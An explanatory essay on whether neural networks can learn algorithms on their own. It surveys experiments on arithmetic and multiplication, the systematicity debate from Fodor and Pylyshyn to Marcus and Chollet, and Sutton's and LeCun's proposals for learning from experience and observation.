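# Whether neural networks need new methods before they can learn algorithms on their own

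## What it means for a network to learn an algorithm on its own

A neural network is a computer program that contains a large set of adjustable numbers. Instead of writing rules for the task, its developers show it examples and let a procedure called training adjust the numbers until the answers are right. Since the 1960s researchers have disagreed about what this can produce. Some think a trained network only recognises patterns, meaning that it chooses an output based on how the input resembles the training examples. Others think training can give a network a real algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that also works on cases quite unlike the examples. They think such networks could go on to work out new procedures, keep learning without human help and eventually improve themselves. Researchers disagree partly because they use the phrase "learned an algorithm on its own" to mean quite different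 things.

### How training works

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless.

To improve them, developers define a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the answers are. For each weight $w$, calculus gives the slope of the loss $L$: how much $L$ would change if $w$ rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step downhill,

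$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over millions or billions of examples. After that they normally freeze the weights, and everyone who uses the network gets answers from the same fixed numbers. Gradient descent only ever senses the slope at the point it has reached. It can therefore settle in a spot where no small change helps, even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

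A language model is a network that predicts text in short chunks called tokens. Most current models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to pick out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict human text. At each position the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If a web page contains "12+7=19", pretraining adjusts the weights to make "19" more likely after "12+7=", and it would do the same for "18" if the page had the sum wrong.

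Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For addition, a calculator could score the answers without anyone writing out a solution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computation when people use the model, rather than from larger models alone.

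In in-context learning, a user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model applies what they have in common to a new case. The model's weights don't change, so it doesn't retain what it learned once the prompt is gone. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as learning during inference, that is, while the model is in use, and distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts by the number of examples.

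### Four claims about adding numbers

In the weakest sense, a network has learned an algorithm if its weights contain a general procedure. For addition, this could be the school method of lining up the digits, adding each column and carrying the one. There are about $10^{40}$ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so no network can have stored all their sums. It must compute the ones it gets right, but it could do so in many different ways.

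In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of 2025 a hundred random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code and usually wrote a short script to do the sum.

Most of the mistakes came from either shifting one number a few places against the other or carrying wrongly where a column added up to exactly 9 or 10. These two kinds made up 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. The carries in these columns seemed to fail independently, so a sum with $n$ such columns comes out right with probability $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of a slip on each. GPT-5 also did better on numbers whose length was a multiple of three, because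 its software cuts digits into groups of three before the model receives them. This pattern looks like something close to the school method carried out unreliably, and fits neither a stored table nor an exact algorithm well. Some trained networks do learn exact procedures, most famously a small one that learned modular (clock-face) addition, so whether a network has learned an algorithm has to be settled case by case.

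A stronger claim is that a network can learn a new procedure after training has ended. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested this with prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where each example sum is one too high. All six language models they tested picked up the pattern to some degree. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and the two best models were nearly perfect after eight.

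The researchers then looked for the parts of one model, Gemma-2, that were responsible. When they replaced the output of six attention heads (the components that fetch information from earlier tokens) with what those heads produce on ordinary sums, accuracy on the add-one task dropped from 86% to zero and the model went back to adding correctly. They found the same mechanism when models added in base 8. So the models did more than copy an answer from the prompt. But "add one" is a small change to a skill the models already had from pretraining, and a prompt that taught addition from nothing would be much stronger evidence of learning an algorithm. The change also doesn't last. Learning lasting changes from experience after training, without losing earlier knowledge, is called continual learning, and it is a harder problem.

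The third claim is that a network can go on learning without human examples or human judges. Addition is a clear example. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The network then answered 50,000 sums of numbers one digit longer, and the researchers trained it on its own answers without supplying the correct ones. They repeated this cycle, one digit at a time, until the network added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

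People did choose the difficulty schedule, though, and training failed badly when the difficulty rose in the wrong way. On multiplication and mazes, the method broke down because mistakes from one round became training data for the next. It worked again once the researchers filtered the answers, either by throwing out those of suspicious length or by keeping those that won a majority vote. Such filters are a weak substitute for a verifier, an outside check that reliably separates right answers from wrong ones.

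Much of the wider argument is about how far learning can go without a verifier. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes pointed out that the chess program AlphaZero had the rules of the game as a perfect verifier, whereas mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without one. He credited their discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and coherent, which lets people pick out their good ideas and build on them.

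The last claim is that a system can improve the method by which it learns. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to train the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. They produced networks of 6,080 and 1,644 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), and he turned the task into a public contest. *57 Parameters Is All You Need* (2026) describes how one entrant, Arseniy Zarechnev, worked with Claude to reduce the network to 57 parameters. They did this partly with a training schedule that began with a high share of carry-heavy sums and later reduced it. The schedule raised the share of training runs that ended in a working adder from about 10% to 100%.

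That is a better way of learning, found with an AI system's help, but it benefited the tiny adder and left Claude's own learning unchanged. In recursive self-improvement, the gain must go to the system that made it, so that each improvement helps produce the next. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) makes a similar distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard such as the adder contest's 99% test, and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the standard or the process of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys study the bounded kind.

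None of these claims implies the next. The 57-parameter adder, for example, has a general procedure in its weights but can do nothing else.

### Representing an algorithm and learning one

All four claims are about what learning produces. Separate theoretical work covers what a network could compute if someone chose its weights by hand, and people sometimes cite its results as though they settled the dispute.

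The best-known results concern recurrent networks, which feed their state back into themselves at every time step. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) proved in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* that a single network of fewer than 100,000 units can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape that can carry out any algorithm. Their *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (1992) cut this to about 1,000 units and showed that the simulation's running time grows only in proportion to the machine's.

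The construction hides the tape inside the activity of individual units. Split the tape at the reading head and it becomes two stacks of binary symbols. A stack becomes a fraction in base 4, in which the digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. A stack with 1 on top and 0 beneath is then

$$q = \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{13}{16}.$$

A unit reads the top symbol by computing $4q-2$, then replacing a result below 0 with 0 and a result above 1 with 1. Here that correctly gives 1. The network removes a top symbol $I$ by computing $4q-2I-1$, which here leaves $\tfrac{1}{4}$, the encoding of a stack that holds only the 0. Every step needs only multiplication by fixed weights, addition and this cut-off, all of which the network's units already perform.

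So some setting of the weights adds numbers of any length, though it needs activations of unlimited precision, which no real chip has. The theorem does not show how to find that setting from examples, and Siegelmann and Sontag wrote in the 1991 paper that they were "ignoring issues of training and practicality of implementation". Much of the theory of what transformers can express remains "largely detached from learnability", according to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), which tries to connect the two by estimating how many examples a network needs to learn what a known kind of short program computes.

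How much the gap between hand-set and trained networks matters in practice varies greatly with the task. Papailiopoulos's contest also lets entrants set an adder's weights by hand, and the smallest such adder on the leaderboard has 10 parameters. The smallest trained one listed has 62, or 57 counting Zarechnev's. Training can therefore produce a working adder, but with about six times as many parameters.

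A network may never learn multiplication on its own. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained the same two-layer transformer in two ways to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. When trained only on questions and answers, it got under 1% right. In the other run, the training data at first included the written working, and the researchers removed a little more of it at each pass until only questions and answers remained. That network got 100% right.

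The right weights therefore existed, but ordinary training didn't find them. A middle digit of the product depends on many pairs of digits at once, plus the carries from everything before. Gradient descent learned the easy digits at both ends and then got stuck. A 12-layer network did no better, but size can matter, since Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95% accuracy. They also found a second fix, an extra loss that trained the network to keep track of a running sum. Both fixes came from people who already knew how to multiply, which weakens the claim that the network learned the algorithm on its own.

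Whether a network learns an algorithm can also depend on its training examples. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can tell whether two points in a web of links are connected, provided the longest of the shortest routes between points has at most $3^L$ steps. For two layers, the limit is nine steps. The network learns the true algorithm if most training examples stay within the limit, but if too many are harder than that, it learns a shortcut based on how many links each point has.

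A network's failure to learn an algorithm with one training method is weak evidence that it will fail with another. In 2023 Papailiopoulos and his colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand so that it worked as a simple computer, with a single instruction that is enough to write any program. A student then tried for a couple of weeks to train such a network and could not. *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026) recounts how Papailiopoulos and Claude Code succeeded that year with a standard transformer of 4.9 million parameters. They trained it only on single steps, but it could then run whole programs it had not seen before, including division and square roots, and it got more than 99.5% of about 800 tests right.

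Two of the changes that mattered were mundane. The researchers split numbers into bytes, at his suggestion, and weighted errors a hundred times more heavily in the few places where the memory changes, because a network that just copied its input already scored about 94%. A claim that networks cannot learn some algorithm is therefore a claim about the training methods tried so far. When a network does learn one, much of the credit may belong to whoever devised the training method.

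Researchers hold four main views about what networks need to learn algorithms on their own. One group thinks they need explicit symbols and a search through candidate programs. A second wants them to learn from their own experience instead of from human examples. A third thinks a machine must be able to rewrite its own learning method. A fourth expects existing methods to be enough at larger scale. These groups disagree on four questions: whether trained networks contain algorithms or stored patterns, whether a network can get beyond human examples and judge its own ideas, whether it can keep learning after training ends, and whether AI systems can invent better learning methods.

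## The view that networks need symbols and program search

The case for explicit symbols began as an argument about the human mind. In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists proposed that thinking consists of activity spreading through a neural network, with no separate level of symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against this in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988). They defended what they called the Classical view, that the mind works much like an ordinary computer program, building expressions out of symbols and transforming them according to their form. A symbol here is a token, such as a word or the $x$ in an equation, that can appear in many different expressions.

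### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained the difference with two toy machines that derive A from "A and B". The Classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. This works for any P and Q, however long, because the operation depends only on the form. In the connectionist machine, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and a connection passes activity between them. Deriving C from "C and D" requires separate nodes and another connection.

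Their main argument has four steps:

1. People's grasp of language is systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand others. Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". No native speaker is like that.
2. Thought is systematic too, since understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses. Whoever can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John.
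3. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and that the mind's operations respond to the arrangement.
4. Connectionist networks have no such parts. A node for "John loves the girl" implies nothing about whether the network also has a node for "the girl loves John". Connectionism therefore allows minds with arbitrary gaps, and real minds don't have them.

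Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where it handles thoughts. They added that a connectionist could just as easily build a mind that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q", or one that draws such inferences only from premises it acquired on a Tuesday.

An older argument held that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Connectionists could deny this, since nobody ever does. The argument from systematicity avoids that objection because it needs only a few short sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that someone could choose to build only networks that handle both sentences in a related pair. They accepted that this was possible, but said that connectionists would still need a mechanism that makes every network turn out that way, and that the only known one was Classical structure. Similarly,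 a trained network may handle both sentences because of the examples it was trained on, and other examples could have left it able to handle only one.

They wanted less added to networks than people often suppose. A Classical machine must have explicit expressions with parts, and operations that respond to how those parts fit together, but its rules can be wired in rather than explicit. They had no objection to networks as the hardware on which a symbol system runs, or as devices for statistical inference. Their subject was human psychology. Even if minds have symbols, it takes a further argument to show that engineers must give machines symbols, because a machine might become reliably systematic by some other route.

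### The connectionists' answers

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) rejected the fourth step. They pointed out that connectionists had made many attempts to put structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1993) observed that nothing in the fourth step exempts networks that implement a Classical machine. If the argument worked, it would show that no network could be systematic, not even one that simulates a Turing machine, yet everyone agreed that such networks were possible. He traced the mistake to Fodor and Pylyshyn's choice of example, a network with one node per concept. In most networks, a concept is a pattern of activity across many nodes, and the pattern can vary with the concept's role in the sentence.

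Chalmers backed this up with an experiment. Five choices each for subject, verb and object gave 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their 125 passive versions. One network learned to compress each sentence into 13 numbers. Another learned from 75 pairs to turn the numbers for an active sentence into those for its passive version. It converted the other 50 active sentences correctly, and a network trained in the opposite direction did equally well. The conversion never unpacked a sentence into words, so Chalmers argued that the network was not running a Classical program.

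The test was easy, though. The compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, and the converting network had trained on 75 of the 125 pairs, which almost certainly included every word in every position. Chalmers himself noted that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already answered this kind of result in 1990. They wrote that connectionists had to explain why systematicity is necessary, and that showing a network can be systematic does not do that. Chalmers replied that a brain wired differently might not be systematic either, so the right question is whether normal development reliably leads to a systematic network. He conceded that connectionists had no account of this yet.

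*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) listed several models meant to meet the challenge, but found it generally unclear whether they did. A later paper, *Systematicity*, reported psychological data showing that people generalise by structure alone. In simulations, two widely used kinds of network did not generalise as far as the human subjects. Tensor networks, which store "John as the one who loves" by multiplying a pattern for John by a pattern for the role, overcame the problem. This is evidence that structure matters and that a network can supply it, although here the designers had built in the roles.

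### Minsky's call for mixed systems

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought both camps were asking the wrong question. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), he argued that networks are "inherently deficient" at reasoning, and that symbolic systems are equally deficient at handling the loose, approximate links people draw between things to come up with new hypotheses.

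He blamed how each side designed its systems. Symbolic programs broke down on exceptions to their rules. Connectionists had tried to build learning systems with as little built-in structure as possible, so their networks lacked the short-term memory needed to search through alternatives or parse a sentence. He thought both communities liked to explain intelligence the way physicists explain matter, from a few simple principles. He preferred biology as a model, since the brain is the product of thousands of specialised subsystems.

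He wanted a system to run several representations side by side and switch to another when one got stuck, so adding one symbolic module to a network would not have satisfied him. He suggested that hearing "Mary gave Jack the book" sets off, all at once, a picture of the scene, a script for giving, the roles of the two people and guesses about their motives. He offered his proposed mechanisms for coordinating these representations in the brain as conjectures.

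### Marcus's test with even and odd numbers

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who takes the symbolic side, described training a small network to copy four-digit binary numbers in *Relations between Variables* (2003). The training examples were all even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. For example, 1010 gives 1010. He then gave the network 1111, which is odd. People shown the same examples answer 1111, but the network generally answered 1110.

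The reason lies in the gradient descent formula. Each digit has its own input unit and its own output unit, with a few hidden units in between. The weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $k$ changes by

$$\Delta w_{ki} = -\eta\,\delta_k x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the input digit and $\delta_k$ measures how much the total error would change with that hidden unit's activity. In every training example the last digit is 0, so $x_4 = 0$ and the weights leading out of the last input never change. On the output side, the weights into each output unit depend on that unit's own error. The right answer for the last unit is always 0, so it learns to give 0 whatever the input. The other three units learn to copy, but the last one gains almost nothing from this. The four outputs do affect each other through the hidden units they share, but Marcus argued that this is too weak a link to carry the rule across.

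Marcus tested whether the network failed only because its last input had never been turned on in training. He added a switch that told the network either to copy a number or to invert it, turning each 0 into 1 and each 1 into 0. He trained it to invert all 16 numbers, so the last input was often on, but to copy only the even ones. The network still could not copy 1111.

He accepted that some networks can follow a rule. If a single unit holds the entire number and passes it through one weight, training sets that weight to 1 and the network copies any number. But such a network could never learn an arbitrary list, like the telephone numbers in a directory. He also claimed only that people sometimes generalise freely. As evidence, he cited his own experiment with seven-month-old infants, who heard two minutes of patterns such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". Afterwards they looked longer when they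 heard "wo fe fe", which breaks the pattern, than when they heard "wo fe wo", although all the syllables were new.

Marcus listed five things a system needs in order to generalise like this. It must

- keep variables distinct from their values
- represent relations between variables
- attach a value to a variable
- apply an operation to any value whatever
- work out such relations from examples

He thought neuron-like hardware could do all this, and left open whether a new learning rule might get a network there.

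Jeff Elman replied in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998) that the failure was harmless. A cat reared without seeing horizontal stripes does not develop the neurons that detect them, and nobody thinks its brain is badly designed. Infants in an experiment have already heard months of speech, while a network starts with no experience.

Elman was more interested in whether a network can use a familiar word in a new place. He trained one to predict the next word on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" never appeared as a direct object. At first it followed the raw statistics, but after 10,000 training steps it predicted "boy" as a possible next word after "the girl talks to". It had learned to represent "boy" much like "girl" and "Bob", because these words shared other contexts. Marcus answered that this missed the point, because Elman's network borrowed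 from similar words, whereas in the copying task each input has its own answer and nothing similar to borrow from.

Marcus's result holds for the network he tested, but how far it extends depends on how the data is encoded. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) proved more generally that, with some input encodings, a broad class of learners, including networks trained by gradient descent, cannot extend a test of sameness to new items. In its experiments, networks failed outside the training set when each item had its own unit, but partly succeeded when each item was spread over several units.

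Designers can also remove the difficulty by making all four columns share the same weights. Whatever the network learns about copying the first three then applies to the fourth. Researchers call such a built-in assumption an inductive bias. Mitchell and colleagues worked through several approaches to Marcus's problem in 2018, according to *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (2019). Transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text, so today's language models avoid this problem. They can still get exact procedures wrong in other ways, such as by misplacing carries in long sums.

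### Chollet's program search

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, set out the current form of the view in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which gives good answers close to its examples and increasingly bad ones further away. He calls this local generalisation. People manage extreme generalisation, coping with situations unlike any they have met, with little or no new data. He argues that a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon, whereas people worked out the physics and needed only a few.

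Chollet defines intelligence as the range of new situations in which a system can act well, relative to the experience and built-in knowledge it started from. Skill at a fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can increase that skill with more data. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to measure intelligence in this sense, and took the high score of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024 as the first sign of such adaptability in an AI model.

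He thinks networks have only one of two necessary kinds of abstraction. They can group things by similarity, as someone might group beetles by appearance. But they are poor at recognizing that two things have exactly the same structure, as a programmer does when she sees that two functions could be merged. He gives the example of a network that learns to sort five numbers. It needs a lot of data, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be trained again to sort ten, whereas a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

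Chollet proposes program synthesis, or program search, as the remedy. The system tries explicit programs until it finds one that reproduces the given examples, and a couple of examples can be enough. The difficulty is that there are so many candidates. A small language with 20 operations has $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, programs of ten steps. Chollet would have a network guide the search, much as a programmer considers only a few approaches. If the network could narrow each step to three likely operations, about 59,000 programs would remain.

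He also wants networks to be able to use built-in programming tools such as loops, variables and long-term storage, and systems to save the useful subroutines they discover in a shared library, so that any problem needs solving only once. He cites AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless cars as early examples of hybrids. AlphaGo's networks guided a hand-written search procedure for playing Go, and Waymo's networks update a 3D model of the surroundings that is full of assumptions engineers wrote in.

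Chollet's diagnosis of what networks lack is less convincing than his remedy. He wrote that a transformer trained on sums never learns the exact method, because a chain of smooth transformations is a poor fit for steps like carrying. But the adder of Lee and colleagues and Papailiopoulos's simple computer both came close enough to exact procedures to cast doubt on this. Chollet also wrote that language models are "entirely incapable" of combining functions, which is hard to reconcile with the add-one results of Ye, Jia and Ren. He could fairly answer that close is still not exact, but that would support only the weaker claim that exact procedures are hard for networks to learn, not that networks cannot learn them.

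### Language models that write code

The most direct reply to this argument is that language models already work with symbols whenever they write and run a program. Chollet accepts this for arithmetic, where he exempts models that pass the sum to Python, but the reply applies well beyond arithmetic. A model that reads Marcus's four even numbers and writes a function returning its input will handle 1111 correctly. The programming language handles the first four items on Marcus's list, and the network does the last by working out the rule from examples.

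Coding agents also run the code they write, read the result and try again. The network proposes programs and a test is used to choose among them, which is close to the guided program search Chollet advocates. It also resembles Minsky's management system, since the model can switch to code when answering directly would be unreliable.

The reply supports much of the symbolic camp's position, because the exact work happens in an interpreter that people wrote by hand. The two sides still disagree about where the symbols should be. Chollet wants them inside the system, in a library that grows with use, while a coding agent can work with an ordinary programming language and a network whose weights stay fixed.

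A few companies are betting that scaling is not enough. Their approach, which they call neurosymbolic AI, combines a neural network with symbolic reasoning. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes one of these companies, Unreasonable Labs, led by the former DeepMind scientist Yuan Cao. Cao compares a language model to a net that gets denser with more data but always has holes. He believes that people form new ideas by continually revising a graph of concepts, and that a model with fixed weights cannot do this alone. "We have to integrate the language model with [a] symbolic procedure," he told the site.

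The company raised $13.5 million in March 2026 for a platform that proposes scientific hypotheses and experiments, far less than the $1 billion or more that several startups pursuing other alternatives to scaling each raised that year. Waymo operates on a much larger scale. Its cars, which use hybrid systems by Chollet's account, have driven more than 200 million miles.

Unreasonable Labs says that in an early demonstration an engineer asked its platform for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, and the platform suggested a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor then put the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got similar designs that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists have published papers on such lattices for decades, so the idea may well have been in both systems' training data.

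## The view that networks must learn from their own experience

Other researchers accept neural networks but object to how developers train them. A language model learns from what people have written, while a child learns mostly by trying things and seeing what happens. In a lecture described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the computer scientist Richard Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling around a play area and examining toys. He argued that people can produce new knowledge from experience in this way and that language models still can't.

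People who hold this view disagree about which kind of experience matters most. Sutton wants machines to act and learn from the resulting rewards. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants them to learn mostly by watching the world, so that they need few trials. Steven Byrnes cares less about where the data comes from than about whether a system can tell its good ideas from its bad ones and build on the good ones.

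### Learning from consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argued that imitating people can make a machine competent at most of what people do, but probably can't take it far past them in fields such as mathematics and science. They thought developers had used up, or soon would, most of the high-quality text that could improve a strong model. Text also can't contain proofs that nobody has found yet. They pointed to AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, where Silver led reinforcement learning research at the time. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

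Much of Silver and Sutton's argument is about rewards. When developers train a chatbot, a human rater often decides whether an answer is good before anyone has acted on it. If an expert marks down an odd cake recipe because it looks wrong, the model will learn to avoid such recipes even if the cake would have been delicious. The raters' judgment therefore limits how good the model can get. Silver and Sutton would instead reward the model for results, such as whether people who ate the cake liked it. They call such rewards grounded. Exam results could serve as a grounded reward for a language tutor, and measurements of strength for a system that designs materials.

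Grounded rewards are hard to choose because users want many different things. Silver and Sutton suggested that a separate network could build the reward from the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, then gradually adjust the mix based on the user's satisfaction. This reintroduces some human judgement, and they accepted that it can't guarantee a good reward.

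Real-world rewards can also arrive late. Sutton deals with this through temporal difference learning, in which the learner keeps an estimate of how things will turn out and treats any change in that estimate as feedback. If a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, and capturing a piece raises that to 70%, the rise reinforces the capture at once, even if the game has 40 moves left. The method can't speed up real-world events, though. A new drug still needs a trial on real patients, and Silver and Sutton thought such delays might naturally limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

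Silver and Sutton also argued from history. A model that copied human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that copied the reasoning of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these views by testing their ideas against the world. A system that can't do that, they wrote, becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already know. This argument is strong against a system that only imitates, but much weaker against a model that writes code, runs it and learns from the result. Silver and Sutton saw such models as already moving toward learning from experience.

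### Whether a language model is the wrong place to start

Silver and Sutton thought that current technology, with the right algorithms, was a strong enough foundation. A few months later, Sutton took a harder position in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and that a language model has no goals, because it predicts what a person would say, which changes nothing in the world. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so nothing that happens in a conversation can show the model that it was wrong, and it can't learn as it goes along. He wouldn't even call what the model got from text prior knowledge, since prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth and nothing in the model's setup defines what is true.

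Patel objected that a model can predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that it can respond to the question, but that it won't change if the user's actual reply is different. Patel also pointed out that a model trained with reinforcement learning had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton agreed that a model can have a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas in the physical world a machine has to learn the consequences of its actions.

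This concedes a lot, because developers now routinely train language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, so "no goal" describes pretraining better than it describes the finished models. This training does not address Sutton's complaint that learning stops once developers release the model.

Patel then asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton saw no reason in principle why it couldn't. In practice, he said, researchers who build in human knowledge get attached to it and lose to methods that learn for themselves, a pattern he had described in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He was generalising from the history of AI, and he admitted that he was speculating about the cause of the pattern.

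The two also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thought they begin by imitating adults, and cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody in the Arctic could work out by reasoning alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but considered it a small addition to trial and error and prediction, which people share with squirrels. He thought that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to explain what lets people, unlike squirrels, reach the moon. Their disagreement is mostly about which part of intelligence is hard to build, and both could cite as evidence a machine that writes good essays but can't learn a new job.

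Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. His position sounds milder in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). He said prior knowledge and learning should be "friends", and Javed said developers could pretrain as much as they liked if the model kept learning afterwards. Javed still expects to train a new model from scratch, because the algorithms he has in mind need to learn how to learn from the beginning.

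They base the need for constant learning on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. Developers therefore can't teach a machine everything in advance. For the same reason, they think it is a mistake to rely on synthetic data (training data that a program generates). Javed gave the example of a drone that finds its way by echoes, like a bat. Engineers would have to understand the problem before they could generate the right data for the drone, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

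Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, replied that newer self-driving car companies do most of their training in simulation. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulator and fix it each time it was wrong. He wants the machine to learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

### Learning by watching

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when self-driving systems go through millions of trials and still drive less reliably. He answered that the teenager already has an internal world model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of her own actions, so she doesn't need to skid off a road to know that taking a bend too fast is dangerous.

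LeCun agreed with Sutton that larger language models wouldn't be enough, in part because much of common sense never gets written down. But he rejected an earlier claim by Silver, Sutton and others that reward is enough to produce intelligence. A reward is a single number, so it carries very little information, and a system that learns from reward alone needs a huge number of attempts. A few seconds of video give the system far more to predict. In LeCun's design, the system learns mostly by predicting observations, and reward plays a minor part.

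The design has six modules, and a car approaching an icy bend shows how they would work together. A perception module turns the camera images into an estimate of the current state, $s_0$. An actor proposes a sequence of actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, such as holding the speed and turning the wheel. The world model predicts the state that each action leads to, and a cost module gives each state a score $C$ for how bad it is. One part of the cost module is hard-wired to respond to immediate harm, such as damage to the car. Another part, the critic, learns to predict harm further ahead. A short-term memory stores the states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. The actor looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

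$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(s_t, a_t).$$

If the predicted car skids, the cost is high. The modules are all built so that calculus gives the slope of the cost with respect to each action. The actor can use these slopes to improve the plan, much as gradient descent improves weights, in this case by braking earlier. The car then carries out only the first action or two before planning again.

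The hard part is the world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to predict what the other cars will do but not where every leaf on the roadside trees will be. A model that predicts every pixel of the next video frame would waste capacity on the leaves. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), compresses the present clip $x$ into a summary $s_x$ and the next clip $y$ into $s_y$, and learns to predict $s_y$ from $s_x$. An extra variable $z$ represents what the present clip doesn't determine, such as which way the car ahead will turn.

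If the network gave every clip the same summary, its predictions would always be correct but useless. Training therefore also pushes each summary to keep as much information about its clip as possible. Designers can stack JEPAs so that higher ones predict further ahead in less detail. When a cook is making crêpes, for example, one can safely predict that they will use flour, milk and eggs, but not exactly where their hands will be a minute from now. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, call this stacked version the building block of the whole proposal.

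LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" part of his architecture because he couldn't say how it would break a complex task into subgoals. His claim that it was essentially impossible to give a language model a new goal on the spot now looks wrong. According to Transformer, current models carry out many long and complicated tasks without supervision. The case for learning from video has held up better. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2, a version of his architecture, learned to move particular objects on command, though it had not seen them before.

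### Systems A, B and M

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) combines learning from observation and learning from action in one design. System A learns from observation, by predicting missing or future parts of what it perceives. Between six and nine months of age, for example, babies specialise in human faces and lose their ability to tell monkey faces apart, just from what they see. System B learns from action, by changing what it does to gain more reward. Babies learn to walk this way, by rolling, crawling and wobbling rather than by first copying how adults walk.

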